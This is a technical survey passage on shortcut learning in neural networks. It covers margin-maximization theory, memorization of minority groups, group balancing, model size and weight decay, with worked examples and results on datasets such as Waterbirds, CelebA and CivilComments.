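The training loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the weights' direction falls only like 1/log t. Halving that error therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a slow rotation towards ŵ.

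The theorem applies exactly to deep networks only if gradient descent trains a single layer and the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, ended at a classifier other than ŵ. Losses whose slope shrinks only polynomially don't lead to ŵ either.

### Tasks that ought to be easy

If training leads to the maximum-margin classifier, we need to know when that classifier uses the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues study this question only for tasks that meet five conditions, each of which rules out a simpler explanation for failure.

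| Condition | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| The core feature determines the label | The core feature is noisy, so the shortcut adds information |
| The core feature has the same distribution in training and testing | The test examples are harder |
| Within each class, the shortcut is independent of the core feature | The two features have a geometric relationship that holds only in training |
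| The shortcut takes only the values +B and −B in training | Many weak shortcuts together identify every label |
| Core and shortcut features occupy separate input coordinates | The classifier cannot separate the features |

The dataset with two numbers per example and the handwritten digits with an added shortcut both meet these conditions, but the maximum-margin classifier uses the shortcut only on the digits. One difference is that digits of the same class vary, while in the simpler dataset every example of a class has the same core value.

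### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues represented each digit image by 50,000 random ReLU features. They measured the smallest weight norm at which the core features alone give every training example a margin of at least 1. This norm grew with the number of training examples. They don't prove why, but suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder digits. Since the minority group is small, fitting it takes a smaller norm than fitting the whole dataset. They call this gap *geometric skew*.

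Suppose that fitting all the data with the core features takes a norm of 10, and that fitting only the minority takes a norm of 3 and leaves the majority on the correct side of the boundary. Let B = 1. One alternative to the core-only solution is to give the shortcut a weight of 1 and double the minority solution:

| Classifier | Majority margin | Minority margin | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core features only | at least 1 | at least 1 | 10 |
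| Shortcut plus twice the minority solution | at least 1 + 0 | at least −1 + 2 | √(1² + 6²) = √37 ≈ 6.1 |

Both fit every example, but the second has much smaller weights. The maximum-margin classifier has a norm of at most 6.1, so it can't be the core-only solution.

The same reasoning limits the shortcut weight w_s. If w_s is between 0 and 1, the core features must supply a margin of at least 1 − w_s on every example, which takes a norm of at least 10(1 − w_s). This can't exceed 6.1, so w_s is at least 0.39. On the minority, the core features must supply 1 + w_s to overcome the shortcut, which takes a norm of at least 3(1 + w_s), and this keeps w_s from exceeding 1. (The argument also needs the majority alone to require a norm above 6.1, which rules out a negative w_s.)

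The informal version of Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem, for B = 1, is

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{V_{\min}}{V_{\text{all}}}} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{V_{\text{all}}}{V_{\min}} - 1$$

where V_min and V_all are the two norms. In the example the lower bound is −0.10, which is no constraint at all. Their proof gives the stronger value of 0.39, and a square seems to have gone missing between the proof and the statement. As q approaches 1, the minority group and V_min both shrink, and the lower bound approaches 1. When q is near 0.5 the two norms are similar, so the upper bound is small.

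A positive shortcut weight doesn't always cause mistakes. Reversing the shortcut lowers a majority example's margin by 2w_s. If the margin starts at 1, it falls to −1 when w_s = 1, and the prediction is wrong. When w_s = 0.39, it falls only to 0.22, and the prediction stays correct. Puli and colleagues make this point and show a case with a positive shortcut weight and 100% test accuracy.

In 2020, Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for the effect in real data. They took a dataset for predicting obesity from people's habits and body measurements, and selected 581 people for whom using public transport matched the label and 10 for whom it didn't. A maximum-margin linear classifier trained on this sample was 99.5% accurate on new people who fitted the pattern and 57.2% accurate on those who didn't. The norm needed to fit the data without the transport feature again grew with the sample size.

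Their experiments with ResNets are more suggestive than conclusive, because there is no single agreed way to measure a deep network's margin. In one experiment, they tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green. Only about 20 of the 18,000 images were green, and colour didn't correlate with the label. Accuracy still dropped by more than 20 points when every test image was green. They explain that subtracting one colour channel from the other gives a copy of the picture in blue images and a negative of it in green ones, so a rule based on that difference works for the majority and fails for the minority.

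### Statistical skew

Even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, training has to stop at some point, and the weights may still be far from their limit. Nagarajan and colleagues solve this case exactly for the dataset with two numbers per example, with B = 1. They use the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, and let the learning rate shrink towards zero. Starting from zero weights, the majority and minority margins at time t are

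$$w_c + w_s = \ln(1 + 2qt), \qquad w_c - w_s = \ln\bigl(1 + 2(1-q)t\bigr)$$

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. This gives:

| Time t | Majority margin, q = 0.95 | Minority margin, q = 0.95 | w_s/w_c, q = 0.95 | w_s/w_c, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

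The shortcut weight rises to ½ ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.47 at q = 0.95, and stays there. Its influence fades only because the core weight keeps growing, at a logarithmic rate. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect *statistical skew*. It starts in the first training steps, when all examples contribute about equally to the average gradient, which moves the shortcut weight in proportion to 2q − 1.

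In this dataset, the minority margin is positive from the start, so the classifier makes no mistakes on either group. But at t = 100 and q = 0.95, a shortcut 2.7 times stronger than in training would reverse its predictions on minority examples. Training with a larger shortcut causes errors on these examples early on, because the minority margin initially changes at a rate of 1 − B²(2q − 1), which is negative at q = 0.95 once B exceeds about 1.05.

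The general theorem covers any task that meets the five conditions, provided the core features have the same distribution in both groups. Up to constant factors, and for large enough t,

$$\frac{\ln\frac{c+q}{c+\sqrt{q(1-q)}}}{M\,\ln(t+1)} \;\lesssim\; \frac{B\,w_s}{|w_c\cdot x_c|} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}{\ln(t+1)}$$

Here x_c holds the core features, M is the largest margin that ŵ gives any training example, and c = 2(2M − 1)/B². Both bounds are zero at q = 0.5 and grow with q, so the effect of a stronger correlation takes longer to fade.

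Copying examples can distinguish the two skews, because a duplicate changes the average gradient but not the set of points a classifier must separate. In 2020 the researchers made two versions of each of 30,000 digits, one with each shortcut value, to get a balanced set of 60,000 images. They then duplicated majority images until these outnumbered minority images ten to one. A fully connected network trained on the enlarged set was less robust to changes in the shortcut than one trained on the balanced set. A ResNet gave the same result on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with coloured lines added as the shortcut. Even the ResNet trained on the balanced set wasn't fully robust, so neither skew accounts for all of its reliance on the lines.

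### Memorizing the minority with noise

Puli and colleagues extend the linear model to allow memorization. Each input consists of the shortcut ±B, a core coordinate equal to the label y, and d − 2 coordinates of random noise δ. The noise identifies the individual input but carries no information about its class, like the ripples or leaves in a photograph.

For n training examples, of which k belong to the minority, they prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature (B·w_s > w_c) with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) if n is large enough and

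$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\,k\log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

The proof constructs a classifier that uses the shortcut for the majority and noise for the minority. Its noise weights are γ times the sum of y_i·δ_i over the minority examples. This raises each minority margin by about γd, but shifts each majority margin by only about γ√(kd), up or down at random. With γ = 2/d, every minority example gains about 2, enough to turn a margin of −1 into +1. The squared norm is then roughly

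$$\frac{4k}{d} + \frac{1}{B^2}$$

compared with 1 for the core feature alone. Memorizing is cheap when the minority is small relative to the number of noise coordinates. This is geometric skew again, with noise providing the cheap solution for the minority. A new minority example has different noise, so the memorized weights don't help, and accuracy on that group is at most 50%.

Puli and colleagues stress that this can happen with fewer weights than training examples. Their proof's constants make C₁ about 5.6 million, so the proof covers this case only for datasets of over 100 million examples, even if just one of them is a counterexample. A sharper proof might greatly reduce that number.

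They also report a linear experiment from 2023 with n = 1,000, d = 300, B = 10 and q = 0.9. After 50,000 passes, training accuracy was 100%, but accuracy was below 40% on test data in which q was 0.1. With about 100 minority examples, the constructed classifier would have a squared norm of about 1.3, more than the core feature needs. The proof's argument therefore doesn't explain this result. The weights may still have been far from their limit, or the optimizer may have had a different limit. (For a version with weight decay, they used a variant of Adam.)

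### Losses that even out the margins

A rule based only on the core feature gives every example in this model the same margin, whereas shortcut rules give larger margins on the majority than on the minority. Puli and colleagues prove that if d < n, a linear classifier with exactly equal margins on all training examples must, with probability 1, put all its weight on the core feature. There are more equations than noise weights, so the classifier can't make all the margins equal by memorizing noise.

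They propose four losses, collectively named MARG-CTRL, that stop rewarding an example once its margin is large enough:

- Spectral decoupling, the remedy for gradient starvation, adds a penalty αf(x)² to the logistic loss. With α = 0.1, the loss on a single example is lowest at a margin of about 1.2.
- The log penalty adds α log(1 + f(x)²), which grows more slowly for large outputs.
- The damped loss replaces the margin m with m(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and T is a chosen scale. The damped value rises with m at first, then falls.
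- The stitched loss follows the logistic loss up to a margin of u, then mirrors it, so that a margin of u + 1 costs as much as u − 1.

The tests used Waterbirds, CelebA hair colour and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". The comparison methods, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, train a first network to guess which examples are in the minority, then use its guesses to train a second. The table gives worst-group accuracies from 2023, averaged over two runs. In each pair, the first number is for settings chosen using group labels in the validation data, and the second is for settings chosen without them.

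| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Log penalty | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Damped loss | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
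| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |

All four losses beat the ordinary loss on every dataset, usually by 5 to 10 points when group labels were available and by more on CelebA when they weren't. The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline, though. When Puli and colleagues tuned the ordinary loss as well, spectral decoupling gained about 9 points on CelebA, compared with the 43 that Pezeshki and colleagues found in 2020.

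### Group size without margin maximization

Lim and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that shortcut learning doesn't need a bias towards large margins. They model the training data as a mixture of clusters, one for each combination of label and shortcut, in which cluster k has share π_k, centre μ_k and variance σ_k² in every direction. In a linear network, the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel are projections v·x, with eigenvalues

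$$\lambda = \sum_k \pi_k\sigma_k^2 + a, \qquad \text{where}\quad \Bigl(\sum_k \pi_k\mu_k\mu_k^{\top}\Bigr)v = a\,v$$

Large groups contribute more to this matrix, so the network learns directions close to their centres sooner.

When the core and shortcut features take values of ±1 and q = 0.95, the matrix's eigenvectors are the sum of the two features, with a = 1.9, and their difference, with a = 0.1. If the variance is negligible, the network learns the sum 19 times as fast as the difference. A network that has learned only the sum gives both features equal weight, so it outputs zero at the minority centres. It must also learn the difference to classify those examples correctly.

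Speed alone wouldn't matter if the network eventually learned both directions fully. Lim and colleagues therefore also derive the final weights for squared error. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the weight along the direction of cluster k has size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

The formula also holds when two clusters with opposite labels lie at opposite ends of one direction, if π_k is their combined share. Suppose 95% of the data lie along one direction and 5% along another, with centres of length 1. The weights are 0.90 and 0.33 when the variance is 0.1, and 1.00 and 0.98 when it is 0.001. Group size therefore has a lasting effect only if examples vary within each group. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters in a plane. The decision boundary tilted towards the larger groups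 when the clusters were wide, and didn't depend on group size when they were narrow.

They also prove that as the spectral decoupling penalty becomes very strong, the ratio of any two nonzero weights approaches the ratio under squared error. This happens because the outputs become so small that the logistic loss is almost exactly a quadratic function of them, like squared error. Adding the penalty to squared error rescales the weights but doesn't move the boundary. In the ReLU network, the boundary under the logistic loss with a penalty strength of 1.0 matched the one under squared error. A strong penalty on large margins therefore doesn't remove the shortcut reliance that squared error produces.

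The same least-squares calculation reconciles this with Puli and colleagues' theorem. Let the core and shortcut values be ±1 plus independent noise with variances σ_c² and σ_s². The best linear rule under squared error then has

$$\frac{w_s}{w_c} = \frac{(2q-1)\,\sigma_c^2}{1 + \sigma_s^2 - (2q-1)^2}$$

With q = 0.95 and both variances at 0.1, the ratio is 0.31. If the core coordinate has no noise, as in Puli and colleagues' model, the ratio is zero. Both results are correct, and they differ because Lim and colleagues let the core feature vary within each group. Their final-weight formula therefore applies to the noisy case, where the best linear rule for the training data gives the shortcut some weight. The formula doesn't explain why a network would rely on the shortcut more than that rule does.

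### Tests on images and what remains of the margin account

Lim and colleagues compared the ordinary logistic loss, squared error and spectral decoupling on images. On coloured digits with q = 0.95, none of the three losses removed the effect of colour. A two-layer ReLU network trained with any of them was about 92% accurate on test data with balanced colours, compared with more than 98% when trained on ordinary digits.

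The evidence from photographs is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and defined a "shortcut label" by inspecting its predictions. This label is positive only for waterbirds on water, so it differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land. Under each of the three losses, the network's test predictions matched the shortcut label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. On CelebA the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. Because the researchers chose the shortcut labels to fit the network's predictions, these labels were almost guaranteed to match better than the true ones.

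A more independent test is whether the shortcut label aligns better with the kernel's top eigenfunctions than the true label does. It did on average, but the differences were small. For Waterbirds under the logistic loss, the difference in alignment was 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.045 over five runs. The difference was clearer under squared error, at 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.008. The measure failed in another test, with smaller birds and no pretraining, where the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background than to the true label even though the background label had the lower alignment.

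Accuracy on individual groups shows the shortcut more directly. The ResNet-18 correctly classified 92.7% of waterbirds on water but only 47.2% of those on land. Lim and colleagues don't report this breakdown for each loss, so their finding that overall accuracy barely changed doesn't contradict the worst-group gains Puli and colleagues measured. Lim and colleagues also used one fixed penalty strength, while Puli and colleagues tuned theirs.

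The margin account therefore explains shortcut learning in linear classifiers with a fully predictive core feature, and identifies one likely cause of it in deep networks. Puli and colleagues changed only the loss and its settings, so the gains from their MARG-CTRL losses support the account. Models trained with those losses still misclassified about a fifth of the worst Waterbirds group and nearly a third of the worst CivilComments group. Noise in the core feature could explain some of these errors.

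Over-parameterization could explain others, because equal margins no longer guarantee that the classifier relies on the core feature once d exceeds n. An example is Puli and colleagues' model with 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in the minority, 100,000 noise coordinates and B = 10. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero weights, finds the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of exactly 1. If we treat the noise in different examples as perpendicular, the shortcut contributes about 0.45 to each majority margin, the core feature contributes about 0.006, and memorized noise supplies the rest. On a new minority example, the shortcut and core feature together give a margin of about −0.44, so the classifier gets almost all such examples wrong.

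## Model size and regularization

Larger networks might rely on shortcuts more because they can more easily memorize the examples where a shortcut fails. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). They used *upweighting*, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups in each dataset count equally. On CelebA, they varied the width of a 10-layer ResNet. On Waterbirds, they passed the outputs of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 through a layer of random ReLU units, varied the number of units from 1 to 10,000, and trained only a linear classifier on top.

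| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, best small model | Worst-group accuracy, models that fit every training image |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy rose with model size on both datasets. The best small models still misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images in CelebA and 17.7% in Waterbirds. The large models fitted every minority image in the training set but misclassified many new minority images.

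The result depends on upweighting, because the larger models lost the benefit of it. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size, below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds.

The same pattern appeared in 3,000 artificial examples with q = 0.9 and a core feature much noisier than the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 71.5% in a small model and levelled off at about 45% in large ones. Increasing model size did not lower worst-group accuracy when the groups were equal in size, when the shortcut was noisier than the core feature, or when pure noise replaced the shortcut.

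### Why memorizing the minority is cheaper

Sagawa and colleagues explain this with a linear model much like Puli and colleagues' memorization model, except that the core and shortcut values are noisy. Each input has a core value centred on the label y, with variance σ_c², a shortcut value centred on +1 or −1, with variance σ_s², and N noise coordinates, whose squared length is about ν. When N is large, using this noise to raise one example's margin by r adds about r²/ν to the squared norm of the weights and barely affects the other examples.

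Once a model can fit every example, long training leads to the maximum-margin classifier. Upweighting some examples doesn't change this classifier, because multiplying an example's loss by a constant doesn't change which boundary lies farthest from the data. Whether the model relies on the shortcut or the intended feature therefore depends on which one lets it fit every example with the smaller weight norm.

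Suppose ν = 1, σ_c² = 1 and the shortcut has no noise. A shortcut weight of 1 gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1. Memorized noise must then add 2 to the margin of each minority example, which incurs a penalty of 4. The core feature gives the wrong label for 16% of examples and too small a margin for many others, in both groups. With the core weight that minimizes the penalty, making up these shortfalls through memorization incurs an average penalty of about 0.46 per example over the whole dataset.

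| Training set | Squared norm using the shortcut | Squared norm using the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 950 majority, 50 minority | 201 | 463 |
| 50 majority, 50 minority | 201 | 47 |

The shortcut's cost grows with the size of the minority group, while the core feature's cost grows with the size of the whole dataset. Sagawa and colleagues prove both statements, up to constants, and then show that the maximum-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong if N is large enough and

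$$q \ge 1-\tfrac{1}{2001}, \quad n_{\min}\ge 100, \quad \sigma_c^2\ge 1, \quad \sigma_s^2\le\frac{1}{16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}})}, \quad \nu\le\frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}$$

where n_maj and n_min are the sizes of the two groups. These conditions require at least 200,000 majority examples. By contrast, an upweighted model without noise coordinates gets less than a quarter of the worst group wrong, given unlimited data, q = 1 − 1/2001, σ_c² = 1 and a noise-free shortcut.

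In this theorem, the core feature is right at most 84% of the time and the shortcut at least 99.9%, so the most accurate rule for the unweighted data would rely on the shortcut anyway. The theorem therefore explains why upweighting fails in large models, but not why networks rely on shortcuts when the core feature is fully predictive, a limit Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge. Puli and colleagues' memorization theorem covers the fully predictive case.

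### Balancing by discarding data

The second row of the table suggests a remedy called *subsampling*, which discards examples at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds this way, but larger models now did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large model trained on the subsample reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The best small model trained with upweighting had a similar average, 88.7%, but only 74.4% on the worst group.

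Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that reweighting could work too. Both kinds of balancing matched the best specialized methods, and group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them. But LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, point out that good results with reweighting had depended on extensive tuning with group labels.

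LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes instead of the groups, which requires no group labels. On CelebA and CivilComments, upweighting the smaller class or sampling it more often improved worst-group accuracy at first, but with further training it fell back to about the level without balancing. The margin argument predicts this decline, although they attribute it to overfitting on repeated minority examples.

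Discarding data from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds. Blond men, the small group in CelebA, belong to the smaller class, so the procedure keeps all of them. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water are a small group within the larger class, and balancing the classes discards more than two thirds of them. Discarding only some of the larger class and resampling the rest gave the best results on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%).

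### Pretraining changes the effect of size

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a text network, under ordinary training. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group. Size made little difference for networks trained from scratch, but larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation is the shortcut. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a ResNet-18. On CelebA, size had no clear effect even with pretraining.

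In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. With a suitable form of class balancing, increasing network size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points among networks that fitted all the training data, and by up to 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, increasing size made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it, most severely on CivilComments. The DINOv2 accuracies in *$A^2$* (2026) also favour large pretrained networks.

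These findings are compatible with the 2020 result. LaBonte and colleagues overstate the conflict by describing that result as a failure of ordinary training on unbalanced classes. The 2020 models that got worse with size were trained with upweighting, and none was fine-tuned from a pretrained network. Under the norm argument, pretraining could help by making the core feature less noisy, which leaves fewer hard examples to memorize.

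### Two effects of penalizing large weights

Weight decay discourages memorization, so it should restore the benefit of upweighting. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA, and from zero to 0.1 on Waterbirds, improved worst-group accuracy in large models trained with upweighting. These models no longer fitted all their training data. Under ordinary training, the stronger penalty left worst-group accuracy about as poor as before or made it worse.

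Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show how a penalty can itself create reliance on a shortcut. They split each input into a core part x_c and a shortcut part x_s, with d coordinates each. The label y is a linear function of x_c alone, plus noise of variance σ². They measure reliance by replacing the core part with one from an unrelated input, x̃_c:

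$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f(\tilde{x}_c, x_s),\; y\bigr)$$

Suppose a truck replaces the boat in a photograph of a boat on blue water. If the model's output still favors "boat", only the water can be responsible. A model that does not use the shortcut has C = 0. When the outputs and noise-free labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on inputs with independent core and shortcut parts is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.4 at C = 0.6.

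The model is *ridge regression*, which is linear regression with weight decay. For n training inputs z_i it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot z_i - y_i)^2 + \kappa\|w\|^2$$

With no penalty (κ = 0) and more examples than coordinates, C averages exactly zero over the label noise, because least squares recovers the true weights on average and the true weights are zero on the shortcut.

With a penalty, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, θ the true weights and P_s the matrix that keeps only the shortcut coordinates. Bombari and Mondelli prove that C is close, with high probability, to

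$$\theta^{\top}\Sigma(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P_s\Sigma\theta, \qquad \text{where}\quad 1-\frac{\kappa}{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\bigr)$$

The vector Σθ lists each coordinate's covariance with the label, and (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ gives the model's average weights over training sets. Reliance is therefore each shortcut coordinate's average weight times its covariance with the label, summed over the shortcut coordinates. The *effective regularization* τ exceeds κ because the training set is finite, and approaches κ as n grows. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs (though this can be relaxed), n proportional to d, and a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues stay bounded and away from zero.

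### Two correlated features

The formula becomes simple with one core and one shortcut variable, each with variance 1, and a correlation of α between them. If the true weights are 1 and 0, the learned weights solve

$$(1+\tau)w_c + \alpha w_s = 1, \qquad \alpha w_c + (1+\tau)w_s = \alpha$$

This gives w_s = ατ/((1 + τ)² − α²), and multiplying by the shortcut's covariance with the label, α, gives

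$$C = \frac{\alpha^2\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}$$

For features that take only the values ±1, the correlation is α = 2q − 1, where q is the agreement rate, so the 95% rate in Waterbirds gives α = 0.9. The following numbers illustrate the formula at this value and don't come from Bombari and Mondelli's experiments.

| τ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Reliance C | Shortcut weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
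| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The penalty makes the network rely on the shortcut because two moderate weights have a smaller squared norm than one large weight. Moving half the weight from the core feature to the shortcut halves the squared norm, from 1 to 0.5, and adds only 0.05 to the mean squared error.

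Reliance peaks at τ = √(1 − α²), about 0.44 here, then falls because the whole output shrinks, but the ratio of the weights keeps rising towards 0.9. A classifier uses only the sign of the output, so a very strong penalty doesn't reduce the shortcut's influence on its classifications, even though C approaches zero.

The formula also accounts for the two effects of weight decay that Sagawa and colleagues observed. Upweighting makes the groups count equally, which brings the effective correlation α close to zero. When α = 0, the model does not rely on the shortcut at any τ, so weight decay can limit memorization without increasing that reliance. Under ordinary training the correlation remains, and weight decay spreads weight onto the shortcut.

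### The shortcut's variance and its dependence on the core feature

For inputs with many coordinates, Bombari and Mondelli derive three upper bounds on reliance. It can't exceed the size of the covariance between the two parts, so an uncorrelated shortcut produces none. It also can't exceed λ_max(Σ)²/τ, where λ_max and λ_min are a matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues, so it vanishes under a very strong penalty. For weak penalties, the useful bound is

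$$|C| \le \tau\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y)-\sigma^2}\;\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{ss})-\lambda_{\min}(S)}{\lambda_{\min}(S)\,\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{cc})}}, \qquad S = \Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cs}$$

Here Σ_cc and Σ_ss are the covariance matrices of the core and shortcut parts, and Σ_cs and Σ_sc contain the covariances between them. The matrix S measures the variation left in the shortcut once the core part is known. If λ_min(S) is small, the core part almost determines some aspect of the shortcut, and the bound on reliance is large. With two variables, S is 1 − α², or 0.19 at α = 0.9.

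Bombari and Mondelli interpret λ_max(Σ_ss) as the shortcut's simplicity. If all the background pixels turn blue or grey together, most of their variation lies along one direction and this eigenvalue is large. It is closer to a measure of availability than of description length, because doubling the shortcut's scale quadruples the eigenvalue.

On artificial data, reliance on the shortcut rose with λ_max(Σ_ss) and fell with λ_min(S), as the bound suggests. But the first test doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity, because raising λ_max(Σ_ss) with S held fixed also strengthened the correlation between the shortcut's main direction and the core coordinate that sets the label. With S at 0.5, for example, the correlation was 0.87 when λ_max(Σ_ss) was 2, and would be 0.95 if it were 5.

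### The best test loss comes with some reliance

A practitioner normally chooses the penalty that gives the lowest loss on new data from the training distribution. For ridge regression, Bombari and Mondelli show that this loss is close to

$$\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma^{1/2}\theta\|^2}{1-\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{tr}\bigl((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-2}\Sigma^2\bigr)}$$

The numerator is the label noise plus the error from distorting the true weights. The denominator accounts for fitting noise in the training labels and gets closer to 1 as τ rises. For small τ, that error grows like τ² while the denominator increases by an amount proportional to τ, so a small penalty always lowers the loss when there are more examples than coordinates.

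They prove that when Σ_cc is the identity matrix and n is large enough relative to d, the best penalty lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising. Suppose an input consists of many pairs like the one above, with α = 0.9, ten training examples per pair and σ² = 0.25. The loss falls from 0.313 at τ = 0 to a minimum of 0.298 near τ = 0.06, where reliance is about 0.15 and rising. The loss then rises to 0.340 at τ = 0.44, where reliance peaks.

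That example uses five training examples per input coordinate, while the theorem's condition requires more than 1,000. Bombari and Mondelli note that standard image datasets have many more examples than coordinates, but MNIST has only about 25 per coordinate. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the result may hold in many cases the proof doesn't cover.

Some reliance on the shortcut lowers the loss because the shortcut helps predict the label in the training distribution, and a model with imperfect estimates of the core weights can use that information. Choosing the regularization penalty on validation data from the same distribution therefore favours a model that will do worse once the correlation disappears.

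### Wide nonlinear models

Linear regression without a penalty doesn't rely on the shortcut on average, but Bombari and Mondelli's two-layer ReLU networks did so with almost no weight decay. To explain the difference, they study *random features*, a two-layer model whose first layer has p random, fixed units and whose second layer is trained with a ridge penalty κ. If p grows faster than n(log n)⁴, the model's prediction on a new input approaches that of linear ridge regression with the penalty

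$$\tilde{\kappa} = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{p}\,\frac{\kappa}{\mu_1^2}$$

Here μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function, and μ̃² measures the size of the rest. The first term is positive even when κ = 0, so a nonlinear model without a penalty behaves like a penalized linear model.

A wide model can memorize part of each training label, and it learns the rest as if under a ridge penalty. This happens because the nonlinear part of the model makes each training example more similar to itself, while the similarity between two different examples stays almost the same as in a linear model. The second layer can use this extra similarity to fit part of each label individually, with almost no effect on predictions for new inputs.

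With d = 400 and n = 2,000, the first term is about 0.05 for the tanh activation and 0.005 for an almost linear one. As predicted, the unpenalized model relied on the shortcut when it used tanh, but hardly at all when it used the almost linear activation.

This theorem does not imply that reliance keeps growing with model size. The first term doesn't contain p, so once the model is very wide, extra units change nothing when κ = 0. When κ is positive, extra units reduce the total penalty. More training data reduces the first term. The theorem applies to ordinary training, where Pham and colleagues also found that size did no harm, but not to the upweighted models that got worse with size.

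The equivalence makes the model less realistic, because a model that behaves like linear regression can't learn a nonlinear core feature, such as an exclusive-or, at any width. The proof also assumes fixed first-layer weights and an odd activation function, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU.

### Tests on digits and photographs

For their Color-MNIST test, Bombari and Mondelli used 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones, colouring most of the zeros blue and most of the ones red. The correlation in their appendix corresponds to q = 0.93. Linear regression behaved as the theory predicts, although pixels aren't Gaussian. Reliance was near zero without a penalty, rose until κ reached about 10, and then fell. At penalties around 0.1, test loss was falling while reliance rose.

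The CIFAR-10 test used 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks. The researchers treated the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core part and the surrounding border as the shortcut, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the border. The noise reduced the share of the border's variance that lay along its main direction. As that share fell, the models relied less on the border and their ordinary test loss rose, for both linear regression and random features. But the noise also obscured the border's content, making it less predictive as well as less simple. The split between core and shortcut is also rough, because a long boat can extend into the border.

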